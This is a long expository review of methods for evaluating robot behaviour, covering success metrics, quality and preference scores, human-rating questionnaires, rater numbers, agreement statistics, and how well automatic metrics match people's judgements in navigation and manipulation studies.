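Robots that handle objects usually get an even simpler score, which records only whether the arm completed the task. Toyota Research Institute (2019) illustrated the problem with an imagined robot that loads the dishwasher and breaks one dish a week. If the household uses 30 dishes a day, the robot succeeds 99.5% of the time, but the family loses about 50 dishes a year.

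A robot can also pass a task despite causing damage if the pass rule doesn't exclude it. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tests language models that control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. To pass the coffee task, the robot must pour at least 150 ml of water through the dripper and spill no more than 5%. The dishwasher rule only requires the dish to rest in the rack with the robot's hands away from it, so a cracked dish could pass. The models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts. A count of passes treats the other 85 attempts the same, whether the dish stayed on the table or smashed on the floor.

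*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) measures how robots carry out a task as well as whether they finish it. It compares six trained controllers on eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as lifting a tray or packing a box. Besides success, it records 13 measures for each task, including the length of the arms' paths, collisions, dropped objects, how well the arms move together, and jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. It also records how many stages of the task the robot completes.

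Across the eight tasks, the controller with the highest success rate led on only 34 of the 104 other comparisons. In the box-packing task, the controllers π0.5 and ACT succeeded in 54% and 48% of attempts, a difference well within the margin of error. But ACT's movements had a quarter of the jerk of π0.5's, and its arms travelled 1.7 m compared with 4.6 m for π0.5. Measuring progress through a task's stages helped to separate controllers that never succeeded. In the tray task, three such controllers got between 35% and 48% of the way.

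The figure of 34 out of 104 needs careful interpretation because several of these measures also favour a robot that does very little. An arm that never moved would have no jerk, no collisions and the shortest possible path, much as controller C has the largest gap. ACT had the lowest jerk in all eight tasks but the highest success rate in only one. Its movements were even smoother than those of the human operators who demonstrated the tasks by remote control. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how learned controllers generate movement, whereas people make small corrections that increase jerk. Success rate also still distinguished the controllers best, so the other measures supplement it.

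### Scoring the quality of a success

Another approach is to work out what a task requires from examples. Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Success*, start with 30 successful demonstrations of a task, which a script performs in simulation. Their software aligns the demonstrations by stage, so that it can compare slow and fast ones, and records how the objects and gripper are positioned relative to one another. Where the demonstrations vary by less than 4 mm, the software infers that the task requires precision. For instance, a peg can take many routes to its hole, but it has to line up with the hole to go in.

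The software then scores a new attempt by how far it strays in the directions that require precision. Deviations within the normal range of the demonstrations cost nothing. If c is the average excess, measured in multiples of the demonstrations' own spread, the quality score is

Q = γ · exp(−c/2),

where γ is 1 if the objects end up in the right place and 0 if they don't. An average excess of 0.5 gives a Q of 0.78. When the researchers made the robot tilt a can by 45° on the way to its place, Q fell from 0.99 to 0.65. The same tilt applied to a ball lowered Q only to 0.92, because it makes no difference which way up a ball is.

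Genua and colleagues also scored 105 attempts by three learned controllers. Q's rankings were close to those of human raters, with a correlation of 0.81 overall and 0.61 among the successes. Q and the simpler measures differed on which controller was best. ACT had the shortest paths and the least jerk but the lowest average Q, at 0.64, compared with 0.71 for π0.5 and 0.75 for Diffusion Policy. In the peg task, the successful attempts that people rated highest tended to be longer and less smooth, because the robot had carefully aligned the peg.

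Q measures how closely an attempt follows the demonstrations, so a robot that did the job well in a new way would score lower. Genua and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that it could also be useful. If every demonstration placed the can with its label facing the user, Q would give lower scores to attempts that didn't. Whoever supplies the demonstrations therefore decides what counts as quality. For now, the method only works for rigid objects and for tasks simple enough to script.

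### Doing the task the way someone wants

A robot can complete a task precisely without doing it the way its user asked. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 312 simulated tasks, separately scores whether the robot completed the task and whether it followed the user's preference. Some of the tasks come with a preference. A motion preference concerns the path, such as keeping away from part of the table, and a skill preference concerns technique, such as picking up a mug by its handle. A user profile describes the person, and the robot has to infer what they would want. For example, it should put the mug on a coaster for someone who likes to protect their furniture.

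Each attempt gets a score d of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it met the preference. Preference satisfaction is the average of S × d, where S is 0 if the robot fails the task, so a failed attempt scores 0 even if it met the preference.

The researchers first tested controllers that had not been trained on preferences. The strongest was π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

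| Type of preference | Task success | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% |

On motion and skill preferences, the robot completed nearly all the tasks but largely ignored the requests, so the success rate alone would make it look almost perfect. With user profiles, the success rate itself fell sharply, because the preference changes which object the robot should pick up or where it should put it.

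Training on demonstrations greatly improved the results, with one version of π0.5 reaching 85.0% success and 82.5% satisfaction across all three types. These figures fell to 37.5% and 28.4% when the researchers changed the layout of the scene, which means that much of what the robot had learned was tied to the scenes it had practised in. The benchmark covers only preferences that people can put into words and a program can check. Fifteen people rated the plausibility of the preferences at an average of 8.35 out of 10, but no user lived with the robot or chose their own preferences.

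### Which measure for which job

Narrow measures are best for debugging. By counting collisions with walls and with people separately, an engineer can tell whether to look at the robot's map or at its predictions of how pedestrians move. In the box-packing task, Wang and colleagues found that one controller made no measurable progress in 66% of attempts and another in 58%, while ACT's failures were spread over the gripping and closing stages. These faults need different repairs, but the success rates don't show at which stage the controllers failed.

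Comparing controllers requires a broader set of measures, with the same definitions and thresholds for everyone. Francis and colleagues recommend reporting as many of the standard navigation metrics as feasible. They also recommend using these metrics in simulation to eliminate bad controllers before surveying people about the rest.

Some measures besides collisions, such as gap size and spills, work better as limits than as scores to maximise. For example, if the hospital requires a gap of at least 0.4 m, that rules out A, and B then beats C on success rate.

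An average is the wrong way to report whether a robot stayed within a limit. Suppose one controller's smallest gap from a person is 0.8 m on each of ten trips, while another's is 0.88 m on nine trips and 0.08 m on the tenth. Both average 0.8 m, but the second nearly hit somebody. Francis and colleagues recommend publishing histograms or similar summaries alongside averages, especially for safety.

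The satisfaction score of 25% for skill preferences has the same weakness. A robot could get this score by earning a mark of ¼ on every attempt, or by fully meeting the preference in a quarter of attempts and ignoring it in the rest. The first robot is uniformly mediocre, while the second can clearly do what the user wants, and the engineer needs to find out why it usually doesn't.

Adding more measures doesn't settle how much each should count. In the corridor, A beats B on SPL, time to goal and heading change, and B beats A on smallest gap, personal space and conflict intensity. If the hospital also measures path length, A leads by four to three, although path length adds no information about these two trips beyond what SPL gives. Similarly, three of the path-length measures in RoboEval rise and fall almost together, with correlations of at least 0.95, so a plain average of all the measures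 would count much the same thing three times.

The choice of tasks also implicitly weights some skills over others. The language model GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. It struggled with precise movements but excelled at tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. Understanding Robots notes that a couple more tasks requiring precise movements might have put another model on top.

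Genua and colleagues point out that combining measures with different units also means deciding how to convert one into another. Francis and colleagues consider the best way to weight them an open question, and suggest that the weights may even need to change during a single journey. In the corridor, B takes four seconds longer than A and leaves the pedestrian 0.8 m more room, or five seconds per extra metre. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the wait matters to the nurse and how much the room matters to the pedestrian, and the log doesn't record either of these.

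## Collecting human judgements

To learn how much the wait and the extra room matter, a team has to ask the nurse and the pedestrian. Many researchers at the symposium behind Francis and colleagues' paper called surveys the gold standard, and if the goal is to measure how people experience a robot, the people who met it are the best source. But the quality of their answers depends on the survey, and the team has to decide whom to ask, what to ask, how to ask it, what to show the raters and how many raters it needs.

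### Whom to ask

Users and bystanders notice different things. In an example from Francis and colleagues, a person being handed an object by a robot may want detailed information about how the robot will move, while someone walking past mainly wants not to feel uncomfortable. A hospital that surveys only its nurses about a delivery robot will learn about the deliveries but very little about how the robot affects people who pass it in the corridor.

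Online viewers are cheap to recruit but can miss what happened. In *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, Pirk, Lee and colleagues had people walk past a real robot and questioned them straight afterwards. In one run at a blind corner, the robot drove onto a participant's foot. An outside observer could hardly see it, but the participant strongly agreed that the robot had nearly collided with them head-on. One run doesn't show how often viewers miss such things.

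Robot engineers are the easiest raters to find but probably the least typical. Industry researchers at the symposium reported that ratings of the same qualities differed among newcomers, robot researchers and "wranglers", who spend long hours working directly with robots. Francis and colleagues give no figures and don't say which groups gave higher ratings. They add that university studies often recruit engineering students, who may have encountered robots in their courses.

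Raters' own attitudes also affect their scores. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured 24 people's attitudes to robots before showing them a robot moving among pedestrians. Anxiety about interacting with robots accounted for 39% of the variation in how sociable people found the robot, but less than 1% of the variation in how disturbing they found it. The 39% is a rough figure with so few people, but it means a panel of robot enthusiasts could raise a robot's sociability score without any change to the robot. Comparisons between controllers avoid most of this problem if the same people rate every controller.

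Researchers can survey genuine bystanders by questioning people who have just encountered a robot in public. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study that used this method with a cleaning robot at a train station. However, no two encounters are alike, which makes controllers hard to compare.

### What to ask

Many researchers use a ready-made questionnaire. People rate a robot on a list of words, and the researchers combine the ratings for related words into one score. The table covers three common questionnaires: Godspeed, the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) and the Human–Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES). The table's grades come from the HRI Scale Database, a website hosted by George Mason University, whose reviewers check how carefully developers built and tested each questionnaire.

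| Questionnaire | Items | What it measures | Sample items | Grade out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godspeed (2009) | 24 word pairs | Human likeness, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, perceived safety | incompetent–competent | 23 |
| RoSAS (2017) | 18 words | Warmth, competence, discomfort | compassionate, reliable, awkward | 85 |
| HRIES (2021) | 16 words | Sociability, agency, animacy, disturbance | friendly, intentional, alive, creepy | 92 |

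Godspeed has the lowest grade of the three, yet *Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (Bartneck, 2023) describes it as one of the most used questionnaires in the field, with translations into 19 languages. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database found that the original paper reported the questionnaire's reliability but no test of its validity (*Godspeed scale*, 2024). The database's maintainers stress that a low grade reflects missing or unreported analysis and doesn't mean researchers should avoid a questionnaire.

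Perceived safety seems to be the weakest part of the Godspeed questionnaire, though it matters most for a robot in a corridor. According to *How Can I Assist You Today?* (2024), Bartneck found every part consistent except perceived safety. It was also the least consistent part in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), though still acceptable by the usual standard.

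A well-built questionnaire can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Someone could find a delivery robot human-like, lively and intelligent and still resent it for cutting them off, so three of Godspeed's five parts are little help in deciding whether controller A or B is better. *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (2020) points out that RoSAS was validated with pictures of robots. That is weak support for using it to judge movement. The paper proposes testing any questionnaire by whether its scores indicate which robot a person would choose to interact with again.

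Researchers can also ask people about the encounter itself. Pirk and colleagues wrote four or five statements for each of five scenarios, such as "The robot obstructed my path", and people rated their agreement from 1 to 5 after every run. In the frontal approach scenario, a standard controller averaged 2.2 over 20 runs, and a version that had also learned from 300 demonstrations averaged 4.3. Agreement that the robot was in the way fell from 4.3 to 1.7. An engineer can act on a rating for obstruction more easily than on a low score for warmth. However, the researchers told participants in advance that the robot was expected to yield, which may have made them react more strongly when it didn't.

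Repiso, Garrell and Sanfeliu, in *Real-Life Experiment Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Collaborative Navigation Tasks*, also recommend wording questions to fit the task, because they found that generic questions make non-experts lose track of what they have just done with the robot. But laboratories can't compare their results if they ask different questions.

Both kinds of questionnaire can miss problems that researchers didn't anticipate. Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues (2025), in *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!*, observe that measurements often capture only what researchers meant to measure. They describe a supermarket robot that recommended a wine but couldn't tell the customer where to find it, so the customer gave up and chose another bottle. A question about the quality of the recommendation would have missed this problem. Axelsson and colleagues suggest that researchers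 also write short descriptions of such failures.

Researchers also often misuse questionnaires. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) examined 110 papers that used Likert scales, which are sets of statements that people agree or disagree with. The papers came from the main conference on human–robot interaction between 2016 and 2019. Only three both designed the scale properly and tested the results correctly. Common mistakes were using too few statements, analysing single statements separately, and not adjusting for the number of comparisons. The other 107 papers' conclusions may still be right, and Schrum and colleagues admit to the same mistakes in their own earlier work. They recommend at least four statements for a complex attitude such as trust, because errors in single answers tend to average out and one statement rarely covers the whole attitude.

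Simple scoring errors also occur. One Godspeed item, still–surprised, runs in the opposite direction from the others in its group, and several teams have had to reverse it before averaging. Pirk and colleagues seem to have reversed an item that should have been left as it was. They reverse the answers to negative statements, but their list for the doorway scenario includes the positive statement "It was clear what the robot wanted to do". This reversal produces the published doorway averages of 1.9 and 1.7 at two locations. Counting clarity in the robot's favour would give about 2.6 and 2.4.

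### Agreement scales, sliders and choices

Agreement scales are quick and familiar. Schrum and colleagues recommend between five and nine response options, because fewer options lose precision and more than ten add little. The main weakness of these scales is that people tend to agree with whatever they read. In one study Schrum and colleagues cite, 60% of participants agreed with a statement, and 60% also agreed when the researchers reworded it as a negative. Mixing positive and negative statements offsets this tendency but can confuse people. To avoid asking for agreement at all, Francis and colleagues prefer answers that fit the question, such as "How safe was the robot's motion?" with options from "unsafe" to "safe".

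A slider lets a rater mark any point on a range, such as 0 to 100. It suits raters who see many trials and want to place one slightly above another. But the extra precision may not be real, because few people could say why they chose 63 rather than 66. People also use the range differently, so one person's 60 may express the same opinion as another's 80.

A pairwise choice avoids both difficulties by asking only which of two robots the rater prefers. To turn many such choices into scores, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each controller i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that

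P(i preferred to j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose 30 people watch each pair of hospital controllers and choose the one they would rather have in the building. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | Choices | Share for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 20 to 10 | 0.67 |
| A against C | 20 to 10 | 0.67 |
| B against C | 24 to 6 | 0.80 |

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so C's strength can be set at 1. A beats C two to one, which makes A's strength 2, and B beats A two to one, which makes B's strength 4. The model then predicts that B beats C in 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of choices, and it does. Real choices rarely fit this neatly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable.

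The prediction for B against C used only the other two rows. A team with twenty controllers can therefore skip many of the 190 possible pairs, as long as its comparisons link all the controllers. The model fails if preferences are circular, with most people preferring B to A, A to C and C to B, because no set of strengths can reproduce that. A vote of 20 to 10 also gives the same strengths whether it comes from 30 people with a mild preference or from two groups with firm and opposite ones.

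Agrawal and colleagues also object to comparisons because a choice between two robots doesn't show whether either is acceptable. B's strength would still be 4 if everyone disliked all three controllers but disliked B least. A team that needs to know whether a robot is good enough to deploy should add at least one direct rating.

### From which viewpoint

Researchers often show raters a robot from above, because simulators draw the scene that way. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether this viewpoint changes the ratings. Their 24 participants, with an average age of 27, wore virtual reality headsets and watched two groups of three pedestrians walk toward each other while a robot drove through. Each participant saw the scene from overhead, through the eyes of the pedestrian nearest the robot, and through the eyes of the one farthest away. The robot passed 0.95 m from the nearest pedestrian and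 about 2.5 m from the farthest.

The robot behaved in three ways. In the first, a conventional planner steered it along a smooth path. In the second, a controller trained by reinforcement learning made it change lanes earlier. In the third, it followed the same path as in the second, but slowed to 60% of its speed and nodded at the participant from about 2.5 m away. Participants saw all nine combinations in varying orders and rated each from 1 to 7 on eight HRIES words, four for sociability and four for disturbance.

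| Viewpoint | Behaviour | Sociability | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | Conventional | 3.90 | 2.39 |
| | Learned | 3.99 | 2.31 |
| | Learned, with nod | 3.99 | 2.07 |
| Farthest pedestrian | Conventional | 3.96 | 2.29 |
| | Learned | 4.00 | 1.92 |
| | Learned, with nod | 4.71 | 2.47 |
| Nearest pedestrian | Conventional | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| | Learned | 3.50 | 2.51 |
| | Learned, with nod | 4.48 | 2.91 |

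Across the three behaviours, disturbance averaged 2.74 from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint and 2.26 from overhead. If viewpoint had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 3.6% of such studies (p = 0.036). The nearest view was also more disturbing than the farthest (p = 0.008).

Sociability was rated 3.71 from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint and 3.96 from overhead, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.21). Only the difference between the nearest and farthest pedestrians' viewpoints was significant (p = 0.0006).

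The data support a narrower claim than the abstract's warning that movements rated as sociable from above may be significantly more disturbing up close. From overhead, participants rated the robot only near the middle of the sociability scale. Disturbance ratings were about half a point higher up close, and even the nearest pedestrians gave ratings toward the low end. Still, a team that relies on overhead clips will probably underestimate how much the robot bothers the person closest to it.

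The nod raised sociability by about one point for the nearest pedestrian (p = 0.023). Agrawal and colleagues call the increase for the farthest pedestrian non-significant, although their table gives p = 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. They did not correct either p-value for multiple comparisons. Because the robot also slowed down while nodding, the study can't separate the effect of the gesture from that of the change in speed. The nod had no significant effect on disturbance.

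The nearest pedestrian rated the learned controller as more sociable than the conventional one (p = 0.009), although both passed at the same distance and would score the same on a metric based only on passing distance. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the learned controller's earlier lane change made the difference, which would fit the idea behind Wenzel and Probst's conflict intensity. However, Agrawal and colleagues tested only one path for each controller.

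### How many raters

With a fixed budget, a team can collect a few ratings of many trials or many ratings of a few. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) examined this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*, for N items with K ratings each. They simulated human raters and two AI models, one slightly worse than the other, using data in which many people had judged the same texts, for example whether a comment was toxic. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings, N × K, that reliably detected the difference between the models.

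A budget of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough in every dataset for at least one way of scoring the models. The best way to divide the budget between items and ratings per item depended on the scoring method. To find which model better matched the majority verdict, one or two ratings per item worked best in four of the five datasets. To find which better matched the full spread of opinion, the best number was between 40 and 240. Based on these results, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) advises that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that teams often need more than ten. This advice suits measuring the spread of opinion much better than matching the majority verdict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per document gave more stable results than two ratings on half as many documents, but it had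 only three ratings available for each item and could not test larger numbers.

All of these data concern text, and Pandita and colleagues did not check their simulated results by collecting new ratings. The logic should carry over to robots, but collecting many ratings of one trial is harder. Thousands of people can read the same comment, but only one person can be the nearest pedestrian in a live trial, so others would have to rate a replay on video or in virtual reality. That is worth doing if a hospital wants to know whether a minority of people find the robot frightening. If it only wants to know which controller most people prefer, more live trials with one rater each are probably a better use of the money.

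Robot studies also tend to ask the same few people about many trials, which can increase the number of ratings needed. One dataset in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) contained comments that the same people had rated in batches of 20. When the researchers took this into account, the number of ratings needed to compare two models on the majority verdict rose from 500 to 2,500. Agrawal and colleagues' 24 participants gave 216 sets of ratings, but these provide less information than sets from 216 different people would.

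A small pilot study can give a rough number of raters. If ρ₁ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items, the reliability of an average over k people is

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁).

*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, uses the Spearman–Brown formula to choose the number of raters. In an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, the correlation between two people's creativity ratings was 0.39, so an average of eight ratings has a reliability of 0.84. A reliability of 0.75 requires five raters at that correlation, or twelve if the correlation is 0.20.

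### Measuring consistency and agreement

Cronbach's alpha measures whether the items in a questionnaire vary together. For k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score).

Researchers usually accept a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 or more. If all items have the same variance, alpha reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula, with items in place of raters and the average correlation between items in place of ρ₁. Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.80. Twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.15 give 0.78, which passes the threshold even though the items have little in common. Schrum and colleagues therefore recommend factor analysis, which tests whether the items measure one thing or several.

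A very high alpha can also indicate a problem. In the study that found perceived safety the least consistent part of Godspeed, alpha was 0.97 for all the Godspeed parts and a satisfaction questionnaire taken together. Participants may have been reporting one general impression of the robot instead of judging each quality separately.

Alpha doesn't measure whether people agree with one another. Agrawal and colleagues' alphas of about 0.91 mean that someone who found the robot warm also tended to find it friendly, and that would hold even if half the participants loved it and half hated it. For agreement between two raters on an ordered scale, researchers can use weighted kappa:

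κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Weighted kappa (κ) gives larger disagreements more weight, usually by squaring the gap between ratings. Suppose two people rate ten clips as bad (1), acceptable (2) or good (3), and agree on three bad, two acceptable and three good ones. On the other two clips, the first person gives 1 and 2 and the second gives 2 and 3. The average squared gap is 0.2. Pairing their ratings at random would give 1.42, so κ = 1 − 0.2/1.42 = 0.86. If the first person instead gives those two clips 1 and 3 and the second gives 3 and 1, the average squared gap is 0.8, compared with 1.6 by chance, and κ falls to 0.50, even though they still agree on eight of the ten clips.

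Low agreement between raters has several possible causes, and each needs a different response. Careless raters contradict themselves when they see the same clip twice, and a team can reasonably exclude them. A vague question produces scattered answers even from careful raters. If raters agree about whether the robot blocked their way but not about whether it was "natural", that word is probably too vague and needs replacing. If raters give the same answers a week later but still differ from one another, they really do disagree, as with the nurse and the wheelchair user, and the team has to decide how to combine their ratings.

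### What surveys cost

Pirk and colleagues' protocol is about as quick as a live survey can be. A run takes 15 to 45 seconds and answering the questions takes another 20 to 40, so 1,000 ratings would take about 10 to 24 hours, not counting recruitment or the time to reset the robot.

Rater fatigue limits how many questions a team can ask. Francis and colleagues note that longer surveys produce less reliable answers and that frequent ones discourage people from taking part. Schrum and colleagues advise against using more than 40 items. Agrawal and colleagues used only half of HRIES, and each participant still gave 72 answers across the nine trials. Asking more often during a trial also disturbs the behaviour the team wants to observe.

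Even the same person's answers can be hard to reproduce. Pirk and colleagues ran the frontal approach 90 times with one participant, in three sets, and called the method reliable because the overall averages were similar (2.5, 2.4 and 2.6). But average agreement that the robot had nearly collided with the participant was 2.0 in the first set, 1.0 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so that question alone would have led to a different conclusion each time.

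Surveys are least suitable where the robot might hurt someone. Researchers often remove part of a controller to find out what that part contributes, and Francis and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee the safety of people who walk past a robot running the altered controller. Recordings and virtual reality let people judge such behaviour without risk. However, Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot's sound, physical presence and apparent danger might provoke stronger reactions, so people may rate the most dangerous controllers too leniently in recordings or virtual reality.

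## Checking whether the measures agree with people

A team that has both a log and a survey of the same trials can check whether its formulas and its raters put the robots in the same order. One way is to go through every pair of controllers and count how often the two rankings agree. Kendall's tau turns the count into a number:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

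Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

In the invented survey about the hospital corridor, people preferred B to A and A to C. The smallest gap to the pedestrian ranks the controllers C, B, A, which matches people's order only on A versus B, so τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. Time to goal, with C's timeout counted as 30 seconds, ranks them A, B, C, so τ = 0.33. Neither measure puts B first. Three controllers are far too few for a real test, because a random order would reach 0.33 or better half the time.

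### Correlating formulas with ratings

Trepella and colleagues drove a wheeled robot among people in a laboratory, in eight scenarios such as meeting someone in a corridor or dealing with a curious person who follows the robot and gets in its way. They ran each scenario three times, with different controller settings intended to range from inconsiderate to considerate. For each of the 24 runs, they computed 11 metrics, including time to goal, cumulative heading change, social work, average distance to the nearest person, and the share of time the robot spent in each of four zones around people. Seventy people then watched overhead animations of the runs and rated them from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people. Ratings differed significantly between the three runs in every scenario, so the raters could tell the settings apart.

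The first test compared groups instead of rankings. A clustering program sorted the runs into two groups with similar ratings, and then separately into two groups with similar metric values. To compare the two groupings, the researchers used the Adjusted Rand Index. It starts from the Rand index, RI, which is the share of all pairs of runs that both groupings treat alike, either by putting the two runs together or by keeping them apart. Random groupings also treat many pairs alike, so the adjusted version subtracts what chance would produce:

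ARI = (RI − RI expected by chance) / (1 − RI expected by chance).

An ARI of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no better than chance. For example, if people's ratings split the 24 runs into two groups of 12 and the metrics put 21 of the runs in the matching group, the two groupings agree on 213 of the 276 pairs of runs. The RI is then 0.77. Chance would give an RI of about 0.50, so the ARI is 0.54.

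With all 11 metrics, Trepella and colleagues got an ARI of −0.04, no better than chance. They then tried all 2,047 possible subsets of the metrics. The best subset, which reached 0.54, consisted of the robot's average speed, social work per second, average distance to the nearest person, and time in the intimate and personal zones. The next best subsets reached 0.42.

The figure of 0.54 is almost certainly too high, because the researchers picked the best of 2,047 subsets and scored it on the same 24 runs. By a rough calculation, if someone sorted the 24 runs by tossing a coin for each, and repeated this 2,047 times, there would be a 43% chance that at least one attempt matched people's grouping on 21 or more runs. Luck has a smaller effect on the real result, because the subsets share metrics and so amount to far fewer independent attempts. But we can't tell how much too high 0.54 is without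 testing the chosen subset on runs that weren't used to choose it.

The −0.04 may understate how well the metrics agree with people. The researchers rescaled each metric within its scenario so that the best of the three runs scored 1, while people rated each run on its own merits. The best of three bad runs would therefore score 1 on the metric but get poor ratings from people, even if the metric ranked all three runs correctly.

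Trepella and colleagues also correlated each metric with each of the four ratings. Average distance to the nearest person and time in the zones around people correlated strongly with unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight. The robot's average speed correlated strongly only with foresight. Existing metrics captured smoothness poorly. Only time to goal correlated strongly with it, while cumulative heading change, the measure meant to reflect smoothness, did not. Social work on its own had no strong correlation with any of the ratings.

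Comparing eleven metrics with four ratings takes 44 tests, of which about two would pass the usual threshold by luck. The result for distance is less likely to be luck because it recurs across several ratings. However, some of the considerate settings worked by penalising the robot for coming near people, so the runs differed in exactly what distance metrics measure. Runs that differed in timing or signalling might have favoured other metrics.

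People who meet a robot in person also seem to care about distance, but only moderately. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 volunteers each walk toward a robot in a hallway five times and rate their comfort from 1 to 5, while a hidden operator drove the robot. Comfort had a correlation of 0.27 with the minimum time to collision, 0.22 with the smallest distance and 0.21 with the robot's speed, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sideways distance and the sharpness of the robot's curve had no significant correlation with comfort. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, a 2025 study of a learned metric, reports similarly modest correlations, from −0.18 to −0.42, for three versions of a personal-space measure.

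Jafari and colleagues combined six measures into a predictor of whether a pedestrian was comfortable, meaning a rating of 4 or 5. Of the 82 pedestrians it predicted would be comfortable, 64 (78%) were, compared with 31 of the other 63 (49%). The predictor therefore carries some information, but it was right in 96 of the 145 trials, only one more than a rule that called every pedestrian comfortable. A predictor based on smallest distance alone, with a threshold of 1 m, was right in 82. The researchers also set the thresholds and weights by looking at the same trials they used to test the predictor, a weakness they acknowledge.

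### Changing the robot and asking again

A correlation depends on which differences the recorded runs contain. In an experiment, researchers deliberately change one part of the robot and check whether the metric and people's reactions change together. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, changing the part of the controller that predicts where people will walk.

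The standard score for such a predictor is the average displacement error, or ADE:

ADE = (1/T) × (‖p₁ − s₁‖ + ‖p₂ − s₂‖ + … + ‖p_T − s_T‖),

where pₜ is the predicted position of a person at step t, sₜ is their actual position and T is the number of steps. ADE is therefore the average distance, in metres, between where the predictor placed someone and where they went. Researchers who try to lower it generally assume that better predictions will make a better robot.

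In the experiment, pairs of participants built towers from coloured blocks at small tables around a 3.5 m by 3.5 m square, while a robot drove from table to table. Forty people took part at the University of Michigan with a slim 24.5 kg robot, and forty at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse with a 227 kg robot. Every pair worked alongside five versions of the robot, which differed only in the predictor. After each trial of about three and a half minutes, participants rated their discomfort on the RoSAS items and their workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire.

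| Predictor | How it treats people | ADE, Michigan | ADE, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ignores them | – | – |
| Static | Assumes they will stand still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | Assumes they will keep their speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | Uses a neural network trained on recorded pedestrians | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | Plans for the robot and people together, assuming that they cooperate | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

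Contrary to expectation, lower error went with lower productivity at both sites, measured as goals reached per second, both for the people and for the team as a whole. People sped up and slowed down less abruptly when the error was lower, but error had no significant relationship with their reported discomfort or their workload.

The robot that ignored people reached its own goals faster than any other version, and its teams were more productive than those with the Human Scene Transformer or CoHAN. People also moved most smoothly around it, and some commented that it seemed more predictable. Yet they reported more discomfort with it than with the Human Scene Transformer. Evaluators who used smooth human movement as a proxy for comfort would have ranked this robot first.

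The same proxy, abrupt human movement, agreed better with participants' ratings in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a hallway study with 45 participants. One controller moved the robot in a way meant to make its goal obvious. Participants rated this controller the least competent and the most uncomfortable to be around, and in part of the study they also moved most abruptly around the robot. Several complained that it ignored where they were. Measuring abrupt movement may detect robots that people have to dodge at the last moment, but miss robots that make people uneasy while following a predictable path.

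To find out why ADE was such a poor guide, Stratton and colleagues grouped predictions with nearly the same ADE and checked how well each matched the person's speed and the directness of their path. Both matches varied widely within a group, even when the ADE was low. ADE measures only how far off the predicted positions are, but the kind of error matters a great deal when a robot has to decide who goes first.

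Two predictions with the same average displacement error (ADE) can lead a robot to act differently. Suppose someone walks straight ahead at 1 m per second, and two predictors forecast their position over 12 steps of 0.4 seconds, as in the experiment. The first gets the direction right but assumes a speed of 0.8 m per second, so its error grows by 0.08 m at each step, from 0.08 m to 0.96 m, and averages 0.52 m. The second gets the speed right but places the person 0.52 m too far to the left at every step, so its ADE is also 0.52 m. A robot about to cross the person's path and using the first prediction expects them to arrive about a second later than they will, so it may pull out in front of them. With the second prediction, the robot has the right arrival time and can wait.

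People's behaviour also made the predictors that assumed cooperation less accurate. The researchers scored how much responsibility people and the robot took for avoiding collisions, using a version of the measure that turns negative when someone moves toward a collision. The robot did significantly more of the avoiding than people did at both sites. In Michigan, people scored slightly below zero on average, and they often ignored the small robot and reached around it. CoHAN, which relies on people doing their share of the avoiding, had its largest error there.

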